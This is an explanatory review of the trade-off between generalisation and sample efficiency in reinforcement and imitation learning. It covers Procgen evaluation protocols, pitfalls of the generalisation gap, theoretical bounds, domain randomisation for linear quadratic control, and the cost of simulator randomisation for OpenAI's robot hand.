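# The trade-off between generalisation and sample efficiency in reinforcement and imitation learning

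## What generalisation and sample efficiency are, and how each is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An agent learning a video game receives an image of the screen, presses a button, receives the next image and perhaps a point, and repeats this millions of times. In imitation learning, the agent receives no reward and learns instead from recordings, called demonstrations, of someone who can already do the task. Both kinds of agent tend to need a lot of data, and they often fail when a game level, a room's lighting or the weight of an object differs from what they met in training. Many researchers think that reducing one of these problems worsens the other, so that an agent that can handle more situations needs more experience to train. Whether that is true depends a good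 deal on how one measures the ability to handle different situations and how one counts experience.

### Policies, returns and contexts

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The agent's policy π(a | s), now almost always a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one attempt at a level, and the return is the total reward in an episode. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

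Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, has no return to raise. It adjusts the network's weights θ to make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise over θ: E [ log π_θ(a | s) ], averaged over the recorded pairs (s, a)

This is ordinary supervised learning. Its weakness is that the recordings contain only states the demonstrator visited, and one small error can take the agent to a state outside them.

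A plain Markov decision process does not distinguish familiar situations from new ones. To make that distinction, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, added a context, a hidden parameter that stays constant and affects both how the environment responds and what it rewards. In their example, a website has to do well with all its customers, whose behaviour depends on their age, location and device. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, based a general account of generalisation on a later version of this idea. They treat each state as a pair (s, c) and require the transition function to give probability zero to any step that changes c, so the context can change only between episodes. The context might be the seed used to generate a video game level, a list of masses and friction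 coefficients in robotics, or the individual patient in medicine. The agent may or may not be able to observe it. This remains the standard framework, and *Before We Adapt* (2026), a study of agents that learn a model of their environment, describes earlier work on generalisation in the same terms.

Testing generalisation then means choosing two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. If R(π, C) is the average return of policy π over the contexts in C, the generalisation gap is

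GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

and the test is "zero-shot" when the agent gets no further training in the test contexts.

Saying that an agent generalises means little without naming the sets of environments used for training and testing. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulator with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 uses values outside the training range, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives no reason to expect the agent to succeed there.

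*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) defines generalisation differently. It classifies methods by the part of the decision process they alter (rewards, observations, dynamics, the policy), and its basic measure of generalisation compares the returns of two policies after the same number of training steps in a single decision process. Most of the field would call that a comparison of sample efficiency. This definition leaves no trade-off to discuss, which is a reason to use the contextual definition here.

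### What counts as a sample

The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. Experimenters can rarely compute this number, so they plot the score against the amount of experience used. They then compare methods by their scores after a fixed amount of experience, or by how much experience they need to reach a given score.

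There are several ways to measure experience. The most common is to count environment steps, each of which is one action and its consequence. One can also measure computing time, or count distinct contexts, which Kirk and colleagues call context-efficiency. Two agents can each train for 25 million steps, one on 200 levels and the other on a million, and learn very different things. In imitation learning, demonstrations are usually the scarce resource, because a person has to produce them.

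A method that needs fewer environment steps can still take longer to train. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares three widely used algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns from fresh experience and discards it after a few passes. SAC (soft actor-critic) stores old experience and reuses it. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and plans with it. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer environment steps than PPO, but PPO, running 2,048 copies of the simulator in parallel, often produced a good policy in less wall-clock time. The comparison somewhat favours PPO because SAC and TD-MPC2 ran in their standard single-environment configurations, so it is better evidence about common practice than about the algorithms themselves.

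Similar trade-offs appear in other work. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two methods each had 10 million environment steps, and the one that did not simulate the future with a learned model reached high returns in fewer hours. *FlashRFCL* (2026) describes learning from a single demonstration per task by practising at length in a very fast simulator. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), advises researchers to report every budget and warns that a method may look sample-efficient only because its simulator is simplified. A claim that generalisation requires more samples is therefore incomplete without the type of sample, since ten million simulated steps may take an afternoon, while a hundred extra demonstrations may take someone a working week.

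### Two claims inside the trade-off

Yadgaroff, Sestini and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization in Game Agents with Data Augmentation in Imitation Learning*, write that "we can increase generalization, but at the cost of sample efficiency", because higher levels of generalisation require more demonstrations or more interaction with the environment. They take this trade-off as a premise. Their experiment, on agents for testing video games, examines the effect of augmenting a fixed set of demonstrations and does not measure the loss of sample efficiency.

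Other papers, including *SegDAC* (2025), which studies agents that learn from images, also treat the trade-off as common knowledge. *VIGOR* (2026) measures sample efficiency and generalisation side by side. After a short training run on simulated control tasks, TD-MPC2 ranked first for sample efficiency but only in the middle for scores under unfamiliar visual distractions. Because this ranking compares different methods, it shows that the most sample-efficient method need not generalise best, but not that any given agent must need more samples to become more widely competent.

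The one-line statement also runs together two costs that behave differently.

When training aims at wider generalisation, the loss in sample efficiency can be measured as the extra experience an agent needs to reach the same score. In an invented example, an agent that practises in a single maze finds the exit in 90% of attempts after 1 million steps. If the same agent practises in 100 mazes, it needs 4 million steps to find the exit in 90% of attempts across all of them. That is 3 million more steps, or four times as many in total.

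The performance loss is how much worse a general policy does on a task than a specialist in that task. Suppose one racing agent trains on a single track and another on fifty, both until they stop improving. If the specialist laps its track in 20 seconds and the general agent laps the same track in 23, the general agent is 15% slower, and more training of the same kind won't help. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a drone-racing policy that was 14.52% slower than specialists trained on each track, but completed 69.8% of unseen tracks, while the specialists completed none.

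An experiment with a single training budget cannot show whether an agent will end up performing worse or just needs more samples. If training stops at 1 million steps, the general maze agent might be at 60% and the specialist at 90%. The general agent would look worse, and only training for another 3 million steps would show that it just needed more samples.

The choice of test matters even more, because it can reverse which of the same two agents is more sample-efficient. The factor of four in the maze example comes from scoring each agent on the mazes it trained in. If the target were instead 90% in mazes that neither agent had seen, the single-maze agent might never reach it, however many samples it used, and the broadly trained agent would be the more sample-efficient one.

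### Data augmentation and domain randomisation

Domain randomisation widens an agent's competence by varying the simulator's parameters between training episodes. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, this means creating a training set of more than one context and sampling from it. Hamed and colleagues, for instance, multiplied the simulated body's mass by a random factor between 0.85 and 1.15 in their narrowest setting and between 0.50 and 1.80 in their widest. The agent has to act in every variation, so adding variety requires more environment steps. The technique also requires access to the simulator's code, which, as Yadgaroff and colleagues point out, a team does not always have while developing a game.

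Data augmentation transforms data the agent already holds, for example by shifting a stored image a few pixels or recolouring it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) limits the term to changes made after the simulator has rendered the image, without access to the parameters behind it. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) extends augmentation from single images to whole trajectories, also without collecting new data. As Yadgaroff and colleagues explain, the technique assumes that the altered state could really occur and that the original action is still right in it. Mirroring a driving scene but keeping the label "turn left" breaks this assumption, because the correct action is now to turn right.

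Augmenting images takes no extra environment steps, but it may still reduce sample efficiency. Kirk and colleagues observe that optimisation becomes harder as either kind of variation grows, which often makes these methods much less sample-efficient. An agent that struggles to learn from the altered images may need more environment steps to reach the same score.

### The Procgen protocols

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games that has provided much of the evidence on generalisation. A program generates each level from a seed, which determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear. The seed is the context, and the supply of levels is practically endless. The agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image and chooses among 15 actions.

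The benchmark has separate protocols for the two properties. To test sample efficiency, researchers train and test the agent on the full range of levels. To test generalisation, they train it on a fixed set of levels and test it on the full range. On the hard setting, the fixed set has 500 levels and training lasts 200 million steps, which took Cobbe and colleagues about 24 hours of GPU time per game with PPO. They chose 500 levels because generalisation begins to appear near that number. On the easy setting, the fixed set has 200 levels and training lasts 25 million steps, or about 3 hours of GPU time per game. To average across games, they rescale each return R as (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min), choosing R_min and R_max for each game so that nearly all scores fall between 0 and 1.

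A Procgen efficiency score also depends heavily on generalisation, as Cobbe and colleagues intended. An agent that trains on an endless supply of levels hardly ever meets the same one twice, so it can score well only by carrying skill from level to level. It would therefore be unsurprising if efficiency and generalisation scores rose together. Kirk and colleagues also object that seeds have no structure, so an experimenter can vary little besides the number of training levels and cannot tell which kind of novelty made the agent fail.

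### Why a small gap can mislead

An agent that has learned nothing plays equally badly in training and testing, so its generalisation gap is zero. Cobbe and colleagues found that in some games the gap was small only because training and test scores were both poor. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods by their test score first, with the gap as a supplement.

This flaw can make slower learning look like a trade-off. A change that only slows learning will lower the training score, and may well narrow the gap between training and test scores as a result. A researcher who looks only at the gap would then record better generalisation and worse sample efficiency.

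*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) proposes interpreting the generalisation gap relative to the score of random play on the same levels under the same test procedure. This baseline takes minutes to measure. Keshari trained PPO on 200 easy levels of eight Procgen games, mostly for 8 million steps, and tested on 100 unseen levels.

| Game (training steps) | Agent, training levels | Agent, unseen levels | Gap | Random play, unseen levels | Agent choosing greedily, unseen levels |
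|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun (8 million) | 5.74 | 5.72 | 0.02 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| Miner (8 million) | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| Heist (8 million) | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 | 0.45 |
| Heist (25 million) | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.15 | 0.92 |

Miner and heist have practically the same gap at 8 million steps. In miner it belongs to an agent that scores five times the random floor on levels it has never seen. In heist it belongs to an agent that random play slightly outscores: the agent completes about 29% of unseen levels and random play about 32%. The longer heist runs raised the training score a good deal and left the unseen score where it was. (They also used 256 parallel environments in place of 16, so training length was not the only difference.)

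In the last column, the agent always takes its most probable action at test time, which is called greedy choice. In the other agent columns, it samples an action from the policy's probabilities. On identical networks and levels, greedy choice lowered the score on miner from five times the random floor to below it in all six runs, but raised the score on fruitbot, another of the eight games. Keshari then read the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested on unseen levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their PPO-type agents, nine of them without any explicit choice at the point of evaluation. Six reported a running average taken during training, which blends several versions of the policy. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong, but recommends testing one fixed version of the policy, stating the action rule, fixing the random draw of test levels,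 choosing the statistical tests in advance and reporting the random floor for both sets of levels. The draw of test levels can change the conclusion. In a comparison of two network designs on heist, the p-value for the difference on unseen levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on the levels drawn.

Keshari's agents were weak, with an average rescaled score of 0.19 on unseen levels after 8 million steps, and the study covers one algorithm and half the suite. The heist result probably does not depend on that weakness, since Cobbe and colleagues' own heist curve for unseen levels, on the easy setting, ends near 2, also close to chance. Random play is also a lenient baseline. Cobbe and colleagues took their R_min from an agent trained without seeing the screen, and on that stricter scale coinrun's 5.72 becomes only 0.14, so the agent with the smallest gap in the table, 0.02, had learned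 rather little.

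## What theory says about the price of generalising

Mathematical analysis of simplified versions of the problem can show whether a better agent was possible with the same data, which a score on unseen levels cannot show. Some results concern how much worse a general policy performs than specialists, and others how much more experience it needs.

### When no single policy is best everywhere

In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) argue that reinforcement learning benchmarks should have a single policy that is optimal in every training and test task. Similarly, one classifier can correctly label both a photograph of a dog and a darkened copy, because both show a dog.

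The principle fails easily. In many tasks built on the physics simulator MuJoCo, the agent observes only the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. Changing gravity changes the accelerations, which the agent cannot infer from a single observation. The same observation can therefore require different actions under weak and strong gravity. When it does, a policy that reacts only to the current observation can still maximise its average return over both, but it will do worse than a specialist in at least one of them.

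The size of the loss is easy to calculate in a case that Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, use in a proof. There are M tasks, each lasting one step, and M actions, which one can picture as buttons. In task i only button i pays, and it pays 1, so a specialist always earns 1. Suppose task i comes up with probability p_i, and a general policy that cannot tell the tasks apart presses button i with probability q_i. Its average return is

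p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + … + p_M q_M ≤ max p_i

so it loses at least 1 − max p_i to the specialists. With ten equally likely tasks the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 1, and further training does not reduce it.

Irpan and Song point out that adding the hidden parameter to the observation restores the principle of unchanged optimality. A deployed agent usually cannot be given that parameter, but it may be able to infer it from its recent history. This is one reason why Atari agents often receive the last four frames, and why robotics researchers give policies a memory. In the button example, memory does not help if the agent gets only one press. If it can keep pressing, it finds the right button after at most nine failures, so it loses reward only at the start of each episode.

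The principle depends on the tasks and on what the agent can observe, so it applies to deep networks as much as to any other policy. Popular benchmarks probably satisfy it only roughly. In a scrolling game such as CoinRun, a specialist in one level can learn what lies beyond the edge of the screen, while a general agent has to wait until it scrolls into view.

### Reading the map or peeking through the window

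Even where one policy is best everywhere, an agent with limited data may do better not to aim for it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. The robot can peek through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that identifies the otter enclosure unambiguously. A perfect map-reader would be optimal in every zoo, so unchanged optimality holds.

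During training, the robot learns to read its training maps perfectly, so reading succeeds in 100% of attempts and peeking in 95%. An algorithm that maximises return therefore chooses reading. In a new zoo, reading succeeds only with some probability q, which depends on how well the robot's map-reading carries over. Peeking still succeeds 95% of the time, so it is better whenever q is below 0.95. If q is 0.80, reading finds the otters in 80 out of 100 new zoos and peeking finds them in 95.

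More training zoos raise q, so the better strategy depends on how many there are. Suppose, for illustration, that the reader's error rate is 20% after 100 zoos and falls with the square root of their number. It then reaches 5% only after 1,600 zoos. With fewer zoos than that, the robot that gave up five points in training generalises better and also needs less data.

Ghosh and colleagues turn the example into a general account. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is one in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The zoo map contains everything the robot needs, but a robot that is unsure how to read it is in much the same position as one that has no map. Following standard Bayesian practice, they start from a prior distribution over possible decision processes M and update it on the training data D. They then define the epistemic POMDP, in which each episode draws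 one process from the updated distribution P(M | D) and keeps it fixed, while the agent sees only the ordinary state. If the real process did come from the prior, the expected test return of any policy π is

J(π) = E [ J_M(π) ], averaged over M drawn from P(M | D)

where J_M(π) is its return in process M. The policy that maximises J is the best that anyone could deploy on the strength of that data.

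That policy can look odd. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that switching gives a reward of 1 at every step, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the reward is −199. Doing nothing gives 0. Always switching is 99% likely to be optimal, yet its expected reward is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1 per step, compared with −0.5 for tossing a coin between switching and doing nothing. Another of their constructions has two equally likely worlds and two risky actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 in one world and −2 in the other. The best policy without memory does nothing, although that isn't optimal in either world.

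Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task very close to image classification. The agent sees a picture from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and guesses which of ten labels fits. A right guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and tries again on the same picture, for up to 20 guesses in total. They trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures. The network estimates the return of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its choice depends only on the picture, so if its first guess is wrong, it repeats that label until the episode ends and scores −20.

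Two simple variants trained equally well and did better on test pictures. One guesses at random after a first failure and loses about 8.8 points per misjudged picture on average. The other tries the labels from most to least likely and loses at most 9 points per picture, or 1 if its second choice is right. This process of elimination is optimal in the epistemic POMDP. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that label. If it gives one label 64% and another 36%, it should choose them about 57% and 43% of the time.

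Ghosh and colleagues prove that several standard techniques, which add randomness without regard to what the agent is unsure of, can fail badly. Their method, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. On Procgen with 200 training levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO on unseen levels of maze, heist and dodgeball and equalled it on bigfish. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's score on unseen levels fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, and LEEP avoided this decline.

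The exact theorem requires a correct prior and the full distribution P(M | D), which nobody can compute for games played from images. LEEP approximates this distribution crudely with four policies, as Ghosh and colleagues admit. The qualitative argument requires only that the training contexts leave the agent uncertain about new ones, which is true of practically every deep network trained on a fixed set of levels.

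### Easy environments, hard generalisation

In the zoo, enough extra training solves the problem, but *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) shows that the amount required can be impractically large even when each environment is easy by itself.

Experience is measured in queries, under two models. In the strong query model, the agent can choose any state and action and receive the reward and a sampled next state. Each such request counts as one query, and new environments add nothing to the total. In the weak model, the agent has to play episodes from the starting state, every action counts as one query, and each new environment also adds to the total. A problem is tractable if the total grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of actions |A|, the episode length H and the dimension d of the vectors that describe states and actions.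 All returns lie between 0 and 1.

Intuitively, generalisation should require fewer samples when environments are similar. Suppose that for every state and action, the rewards in any two environments differ by at most ξ_r and the distributions over next states by at most ξ_tr. The Simulation Lemma then limits the difference in any policy's return between the two environments to H(ξ_r + ξ_tr). With H = 100, identical dynamics and rewards that differ by at most 0.0001, the limit is 0.01, so a policy specialised to one environment does well in all of them. If the rewards differ by up to 0.01, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because it covers the whole range of possible returns.

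Malik and colleagues add a second requirement, that a single policy be nearly optimal in every environment, as measured from the starting state. The two requirements together, called Weak Proximity, come close to unchanged optimality but are still not enough for sample-efficient generalisation.

The proof uses a binary tree of depth H, in which each action leads left or right. The path to one hidden leaf gives a total reward of 1 in every environment. Halfway down, the tree has split into 2^(H/2 − 1) subtrees, and every subtree without this leaf contains a decoy, a path that also gives a total reward of 1 but whose position changes from one environment to the next. An agent in a single environment can easily find a rewarding path by entering any subtree, searching a few levels until it finds a reward, and following the rewards to the end. But that path is almost certainly a decoy, which earns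 almost nothing in other environments. To generalise, the agent must find the one subtree without a decoy, and nothing in the upper half of the tree shows where it is. With H = 60, there are about 537 million subtrees.

Malik and colleagues conclude that any algorithm needs on the order of min(|A|^H, 2^d) queries to come within 1/4 of the best linear policy with probability at least 1/2, even under the strong query model. The tree in the proof seems to give an exponent nearer H/2 than H, but the growth is exponential either way. An agent that can adapt at test time still needs exponentially many queries in training if it is to solve a new environment faster than it could from scratch.

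The Strong Proximity condition restores tractability by requiring the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, not just from the start. This rules out the decoys, since no single policy can follow a path that changes between environments. It also makes a simple algorithm work. At each step the agent tries every action in many sampled environments, estimates the best return still available after each one, averages over the environments and takes the action with the highest average. In the tree with decoys, going left and going right both look worth 1 in every environment, so the averages don't show which way to go. Under Strong Proximity, a single policy comes close to the best return in every environment, so the agent can nearly achieve the averages.

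The algorithm is tractable, but it samples (H²/ε²) log(2H|A|/δ) environments at each step to come within ε of the best policy with probability 1 − δ, assuming the other approximations are exact. For ten steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 67,000 environments per step. The guarantee also requires the environments to share all their states and to have identical, deterministic transitions, which excludes even two mazes with different walls. Malik and colleagues describe it as several steps removed from practice.

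The lower bound, by contrast, applies to every algorithm, including deep networks, but it describes the worst case. A real game level usually contains visible clues, such as walls, enemies and a coin, that the tree omits by design. Irpan and Song constructed a similarly extreme case from cryptography, in which the agent sees a scrambled version of the true state. The agent can learn from few samples to predict the next scrambled observation, but to reach a new target in a new episode it must undo the scrambling, which takes more than polynomially many samples. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) states more generally that generalising from a few contexts is impossible without enough structure and prior information.

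### What other environments can save

Training on related environments might at least give a head start to an agent that can keep learning in the new one. Ye and colleagues measure this head start by regret, the total return the agent loses over K test episodes compared with the optimal policy for that environment. Training can teach the agent at most the distribution D that the environments come from, so they assume it already knows D exactly. For a family of problems that resemble choosing among slot machines, they prove that this knowledge reduces regret by at most a factor of 16 as K grows without limit, and they conjecture that the true factor can be close to 1. The agent's prior knowledge stays fixed, while its experience of the actual environment keeps growing and eventually far exceeds it.

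Pre-training can help a great deal when the number of test episodes, K, is fixed. Ye and colleagues define C(D) as the smallest number of environments whose total probability under the distribution D is at least 1 − 1/√K. Their algorithm first collects a small set of policies that covers nearly all environments. At test time it tries them in order of expected return and drops any that falls short. Its regret grows roughly as √(C(D)K), compared with √(SAHK) for learning from scratch, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. With 20 possible environments, 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps per episode and 10,000 test episodes, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is about 450 with pre-training and 100,000 without it. The most an agent could lose is 10,000, so the bound for learning from scratch guarantees nothing here.

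To achieve this saving, the algorithm needs to sample on the order of C(D)K environments in pre-training, which is 200,000 draws in this example. Ye and colleagues also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee lower regret for every such distribution, however much pre-training it does.

If the agent cannot learn at test time, it cannot always match the specialists, as the button example shows, so the sensible target is the policy with the best average performance. Ye and colleagues show that the number of training environments needed to come within ε of that performance grows like log N / ε², where N measures the size of the policy class. For a smooth policy with d adjustable weights, log N is roughly proportional to d. A network with a million weights and ε = 0.1 would need about 100 million environments, but Procgen agents generalise to some extent after training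 on 200 or 500 levels, so the formula is far too loose to explain how networks generalise. Ye and colleagues' algorithm also counts visits to individual states, which is impossible when every state is an image.

Researchers are trying to tighten such guarantees. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives bounds for models that generate text, with a penalty that depends on how far the model can be compressed. The bounds cover deterministic environments and some random ones, but not environments that change between training and deployment.

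Learning from a fixed dataset adds a further difficulty. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that recordings from several environments, if not labelled by environment, are indistinguishable from recordings of one averaged environment. Their example has two environments and three actions. Because the recorded behaviour favours the best action in each environment, the top and bottom actions appear to give a reward of 1 and the middle one 0. The true averages over the two environments are 0 for the top and bottom actions and 0.5 for the middle one. An algorithm that relies on the pooled data picks the wrong actions, and more data of the same kind won't help.

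When each recording is labelled with its environment, Wang and colleagues can guarantee generalisation. They evaluate policies separately in each environment and lower the estimates where data are scarce. The remaining error has two parts. One shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of environments. The other depends on how well the recordings in each environment cover what the best general policy would do, and under favourable conditions it shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of recordings per environment. Collecting more recordings in the same environments does not reduce the first part, which is a good reason to count environments and environment steps separately. One of their algorithms needs at least 400H² log|A| / ε² environments. For H = 10 steps, |A| = 15 actions and an error of ε = 1 on a scale that runs to 10, that is about 108,000.

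Their concrete rates assume independently drawn environments, recordings with thorough exploration, and dynamics that are linear in a set of features known in advance. A deep network learns its features, so it does not meet the last assumption. The warning about unlabelled data does not depend on that assumption.

### A case where randomisation is free in the long run

Linear quadratic control, a standard test problem in control theory, is an example where training for variety carries no penalty. The state of a system evolves as x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + noise, the controller sets the input u_t as a linear function of the state, and the cost is quadratic in both. The designer does not know the matrices A and B and estimates them from N experiments.

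*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design the controller. Certainty equivalence treats the estimated system as the true one. Robust control minimises the worst excess cost over all systems in a confidence region around the estimate. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the same region.

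A controller's excess cost is its cost above that of the best controller for the true system. The bound on this excess after N experiments depends on a matrix G, which combines how sensitive the cost is to errors in each unknown parameter with how little can be learned about that parameter from each experiment. For certainty equivalence and domain randomisation, the leading term is tr(G)/N, where tr(G) is the sum of the diagonal entries. Earlier work had shown that no method can improve on that rate. For robust control, the leading term is d‖G‖/N, where d is the number of unknown parameters and ‖G‖ is the largest entry when G is diagonal with positive entries.

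With four unknown parameters and a diagonal G with entries 10, 1, 1 and 1, the trace is 13 and the largest entry is 10, so the leading terms are 13/N and 40/N. Robust control has the larger term because it in effect treats every parameter as if it mattered as much as the most sensitive one. If all four entries were equal, the two terms would be the same.

| Method | Leading term | In the example | Burn-in (the part that differs) |
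|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(G)/N | 13/N | ‖P‖^10 |
| Domain randomisation | tr(G)/N | 13/N | ‖P‖^11 · max(‖B‖, 1)^16 |
| Robust control | d‖G‖/N | 40/N | the larger of ‖P‖^4 and 1/r² |

These are upper bounds up to constants, not predicted costs. With the theorems' constants and 95% confidence, and without the terms that shrink faster, they become about 1,590/N and 4,920/N. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control must be slower but have not proved it, so the gap could in principle be an artefact of the proof.

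The last column concerns the burn-in, the number of experiments sufficient for each bound to hold. P is a matrix that grows as the system becomes harder to control, and r measures how far the parameters can vary before one controller can no longer stabilise all the resulting systems. Robust control can have a much shorter burn-in, and a one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the true value of A is 1.05, so the state grows without control, but the estimate is 1.01. With B = 1 and a heavy penalty on control, the certainty-equivalent controller multiplies the state by −0.0424. This would stabilise the estimated system, whose state would be multiplied by 1.01 − 0.0424 = 0.9676 at each step. The true state is multiplied by 1.0076, so it diverges and the cost is infinite. A controller designed to stabilise a range of values that includes 1.05 avoids this.

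Here the more cautious policy needs less data to be usable, and performs worse only when data are plentiful. In simulations of a three-dimensional system with 500 random seeds, both robust control and domain randomisation stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomisation then improved faster than robust control and caught up with certainty equivalence. It also had an early advantage on a simulated pendulum, but this advantage has not been proved. The burn-in that Fujinami and colleagues can prove for domain randomisation is longer than the one for certainty equivalence.

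They also had no proof that their algorithm finds the domain-randomised controller. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves that a different algorithm does so under an added condition, and leaves nonlinear systems and finite-sample guarantees to future work.

Deep networks in robotics fall outside these assumptions. The systems they control are nonlinear, and the simulators are usually wrong in ways that no parameter setting would fix, whereas the proofs assume that the true system belongs to the modelled family. The theory also uses a narrower test than most studies of generalisation, because the controller has to work on one fixed system that the designer does not know exactly, rather than on many different systems.

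The choice of randomisation range also affects performance. The general form of the bound contains an extra term proportional to the variance of the randomised parameters. In the analysis, this term shrinks as 1/N because the confidence region shrinks as data accumulate. Robotics teams often randomise over a fixed, wide range of masses and frictions, so the variance does not shrink. The bound covers only narrow ranges and cannot quantify the effect in this case, but it gives a reason to expect a lasting loss of performance.

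## Training on more varied environments

The most direct way to make an agent cope with more situations is to train it in more of them, by randomising a simulator or generating more game levels. In some measurements this takes more than thirty times as much experience, and in others it takes no more. Much of the difference seems to depend on how far a skill learned in one context carries over to the next.

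### Why variety costs experience

With a fixed number of training steps, an agent that trains in more contexts gets fewer steps in each. A Procgen agent that trains for 200 million steps gets 2 million steps per level on 100 levels, but 2,000 per level on 100,000 levels. If nothing learned in one level helped in any other, the agent with 100,000 levels would need a thousand times as many steps to become equally good at each. But levels of the same game share rules, such as how the character jumps and what kills it, so the actual increase is far smaller.

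Variety also makes each update less reliable. An algorithm such as PPO improves the policy by following the gradient, the direction of change in the network's weights that raises the return fastest, and it estimates this direction from a batch of recent episodes. If every episode comes from one context, the estimate is noisy only because the agent's actions and the environment are partly random. If each episode has its own context, the differences between contexts add more noise. For n episodes with independently drawn contexts, the variance of the estimate is

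(average variance within a context + variance between contexts) / n

If the variance between contexts is three times the variance within one, the total variance is four times the variance within one context. The agent then needs four times as many episodes per update to estimate the update direction as reliably as it would when training on a single context.

Cobbe and colleagues suspected this problem when Rainbow, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, struggled to learn anything useful on Procgen with its usual settings. Its scores improved greatly when they averaged gradients from eight parallel workers, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, saw a related effect in a simulated arm that pushes a puck. When trained with friction and damping drawn uniformly at random, the arm learned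 to handle a difficult unseen setting but later lost the skill. They attribute this to the random mixture of easy and hard settings, which can teach a behaviour and then undo it.

Finally, a policy for many contexts is a more complicated function to fit. A small network often used for Atari games almost completely failed to train on Procgen's full range of levels. Larger networks improved both sample efficiency and generalisation in Cobbe and colleagues' tests, so some of the extra data that varied training seems to need may be due to using too small a network.

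### The bill for a robot hand

The clearest measurement comes from *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), in which OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. A new target appeared each time the hand succeeded, and the trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. All the training took place in simulation because the real hand could not have collected the millions of samples the algorithm needed.

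At the start of each episode, the simulator multiplied masses by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, surface friction by 0.7 to 1.3 and joint damping by 0.3 to 3. It also added noise to the position readings, delayed some actions and pushed the block with small random forces, to imitate effects it did not otherwise model.

Without randomisation, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task. With everything randomised, it needed about 100 years to perform equally well. On OpenAI's cluster, which simulated about two years per hour, that was 1.5 hours against 50. Most of the extra time went into coping with different physics. Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran five policies on the real hand, ten trials each:

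| What the training simulator randomised | Median consecutive goals | Mean | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| Everything except observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
| Everything except physics | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Everything except unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

The thirty-three-fold difference in samples applies only when each policy is scored in the simulator it trained in. On the real robot hand the comparison reverses, as it did for the invented maze agents earlier. The policy that needed fewer samples reached its target in simulation after 3 years but was almost useless on the robot, and there is little reason to think that more practice in the same simulator would have helped.

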